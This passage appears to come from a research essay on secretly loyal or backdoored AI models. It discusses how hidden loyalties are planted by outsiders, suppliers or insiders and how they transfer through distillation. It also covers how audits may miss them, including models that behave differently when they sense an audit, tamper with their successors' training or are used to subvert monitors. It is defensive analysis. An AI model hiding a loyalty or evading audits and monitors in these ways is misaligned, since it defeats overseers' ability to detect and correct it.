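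A trait can also persist without showing in a model's answers. When Vo and colleagues removed the model's default system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their internal activations were still shifted towards the teachers'. Adding a student's shift to the original model made it mention owls in about 19% of answers, even without that prompt. No one yet knows whether a student whose answers show no trace of a trait can still pass it on.

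Traits could in principle grow stronger as models train on each other's outputs. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models on their predecessors' outputs without hiding the trait. The seven traits, which included sycophancy, misalignment and pessimism about Nvidia's shares, usually faded or stayed about the same. In one type of training, they grew clearly stronger in only 12 of 270 trials. Traits grew reliably only when the researchers kept updating the same model with DPO and always treated its latest answers as the preferred ones. This growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the original model. Stronger traits also tended to come with worse writing, which a developer might notice.

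A broad loyalty may be more fragile than any of these traits because it requires several abilities to work together. Suppose a student notices an opportunity half the time, chooses a useful action half the time and hides that action half the time. If these are independent, it succeeds at all three on only one opportunity in eight, and the actions it fails to hide would expose it. A capable student might make up for some of the missing skill on its own, but it would still need to have acquired the aim.

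### Whether present audits would catch a loyalty

Davidson wrote in January 2026 that black-box audits "could probably catch a secret loyalty", though he expected this to change as models get better at hiding things. Lamerton and Roger published contrary evidence four months later. They tried five ways of getting a model to reveal its loyalty by questioning it or having it continue a text, with 30 answers for each. None of these exposed the loyalty in any of their models when the auditor lacked the principal's name, even if the auditor knew the condition that activated the loyalty.

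When the auditor did know the principal, between 0% and 17% of the main models' answers exposed the loyalty, depending on the model and the technique. Even a 10% rate would be useful to an auditor, because 30 independent answers would include at least one revealing answer about 96% of the time. But for the models trained on diluted data, the rate was at most about 3%, and usually zero. The researchers also knew what to look for when they checked the answers.

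These results count heavily against Davidson's claim if it covers narrow loyalties. Elsewhere in the same note, however, he describes loyalties that depend on a password as very hard for audits to catch, so he may have had broader ones in mind. A loyalty that is active more often gives an auditor more chances. If it shows in a share a of test conversations, the probability of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

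1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

If the secret loyalty shows up in 1% of conversations, testing 300 conversations would reveal it about 95% of the time. If it shows up in one in 100,000, the same test would reveal it only 0.3% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in an audit as in use. A broadly loyal model would have a reason to behave differently during an audit, and a capable one might recognise that it is being audited. Davidson's view is therefore plausible for broad loyalties in models that hide them badly, but nobody has tested it on a broad loyalty in a capable model. Developers can also examine a model's weights and activations, which Lamerton and Roger did not try.

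### Outsiders, suppliers and insiders

For an outsider who posts text on the web, the main difficulty is planting the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger used roughly 40,000 poisoned conversations to plant even a narrow one. At the rate Graf and colleagues estimated for reader comments, an outsider would have to try about 30 million web pages to get that many conversations into a pretraining dataset. A cleverer design might need far fewer. The outsider's text would then have to survive all of the developer's post-training, and the outsider could not correct the result.

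Suppliers are in a stronger position, but their limits depend on what they supply. A company that releases a model can train a loyalty into it without making the data look harmless, because its customers never see that data. But the loyalty has to persist, since customers may train the model again. If the company instead sells a teacher model's answers, the loyalty has to transfer to the student, which may fail if the student is built on a different model or the customer mixes in other data. A supplier that sells poisoned examples needs neither a loyal teacher nor transfer, but the customer can inspect everything it sends.

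An insider at an AI company can avoid many of these limits. They may know which base model the company will use, which makes transfer through unrelated data much more likely. They may be able to poison the data late in training and do it again if the loyalty fades. Their main constraint is concealment, because every intervention can leave a trace in logs or attract a colleague's attention. Persistence still matters if they want the loyalty to outlast their access.

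The most powerful insiders might not need poisoned data. Davidson warns that they could replace a deployed model with one they had trained or instructed to be loyal, and he suspects that leading companies can't yet reliably prevent this. He also describes how a password could spread without training if one running copy of a model passed it on to others.

Automated AI research could change the comparison further, because once models do most of the work of building their successors, a loyal model could tamper with the next one's training directly. The loyalty then wouldn't have to survive in ordinary outputs. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* expects attackers to wait until then, partly because they would want an AI researcher's help to plant the loyalty. If that is right, weak transfer in today's experiments offers little protection against the most serious scenario, which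 would depend on whether attackers could plant and hide the first loyalty.

### Defences and the premises they attack

Controlling the training pipeline makes it harder to plant the behaviour in the first place. Davidson recommends recording all training data so that nobody can secretly alter the record, auditing the trained model, and preventing anyone from replacing it afterwards. The record would not stop harmless-looking data from entering, but it would prevent untracked additions and give investigators something to search if an audit raised suspicion. He also suggests limiting who knows how the company filters its data, so that an attacker can't keep adjusting the poison until it passes. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer* adds that several people should have to approve changes to important parts of the pipeline. These measures are particularly useful against a lone insider,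 but less so against senior executives who can override them.

Further training on clean data is a defence against persistence, and it works best when the defender is the last to train the model. Davidson proposes testing whether a company can remove an unknown password by training several known passwords into the model and then training those out. *Backdoor Collapse* uses a similar approach. Like other removal methods, this is more promising for backdoors than for broad loyalties.

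To interrupt transfer, a developer can keep records of which model wrote each dataset and avoid training a student on output from a suspect teacher built on the same base model. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* also recommends having models from several companies check each other's work, because one attacker is unlikely to have compromised them all. Distillation between companies could weaken this safeguard, since a student might share some of its teacher's loyalty and overlook the same things. Current evidence suggests that distillation between companies would rarely pass on a complex loyalty, but a company choosing an independent checker should still ask what that model was trained on.

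Testing for loyalty to particular principals can make concealment harder. An auditor can't list every possible hidden aim, but can list the people and organisations most likely to plant a loyalty. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates about 25 high-priority principals, and 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones if the list includes all the technical staff with access to training. The auditor can then give the model requests that differ only in who benefits and compare its behaviour.

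The number of conditions is a bigger problem than the number of principals. With 25 principals, 100 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, an audit would take 50,000 conversations. A large company could afford that, but the audit would still miss a loyalty whose condition was not among the 100. Lamerton and Roger think searching every combination is too expensive even for a moderately broad list, and suggest starting with the most likely attackers.

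Auditors could also pose as the principal. A model that accepts instructions from Halden has to decide whether a message comes from Halden, and *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer* points out that a convincing imitation might reveal the loyalty. An attacker who expects this can train the model to ignore obvious imitations, so auditors would need to include realistic details that only the principal is likely to know.

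No defence directly targets a model's ability to understand people's interests and find ways to serve them, because developers want their models to have it. But they can limit what a secretly loyal model is able to do with that ability. Banerjee and Aarne recommend monitoring models in use and blocking harmful actions, because they assume nobody can be certain a model is clean. Monitoring matters most where models select data, write training code or evaluate their successors, since a secretly loyal model would have to act there to pass its loyalty on deliberately. The monitor must also be trustworthy, and Davidson warns that someone with a password could take control of monitoring models too.
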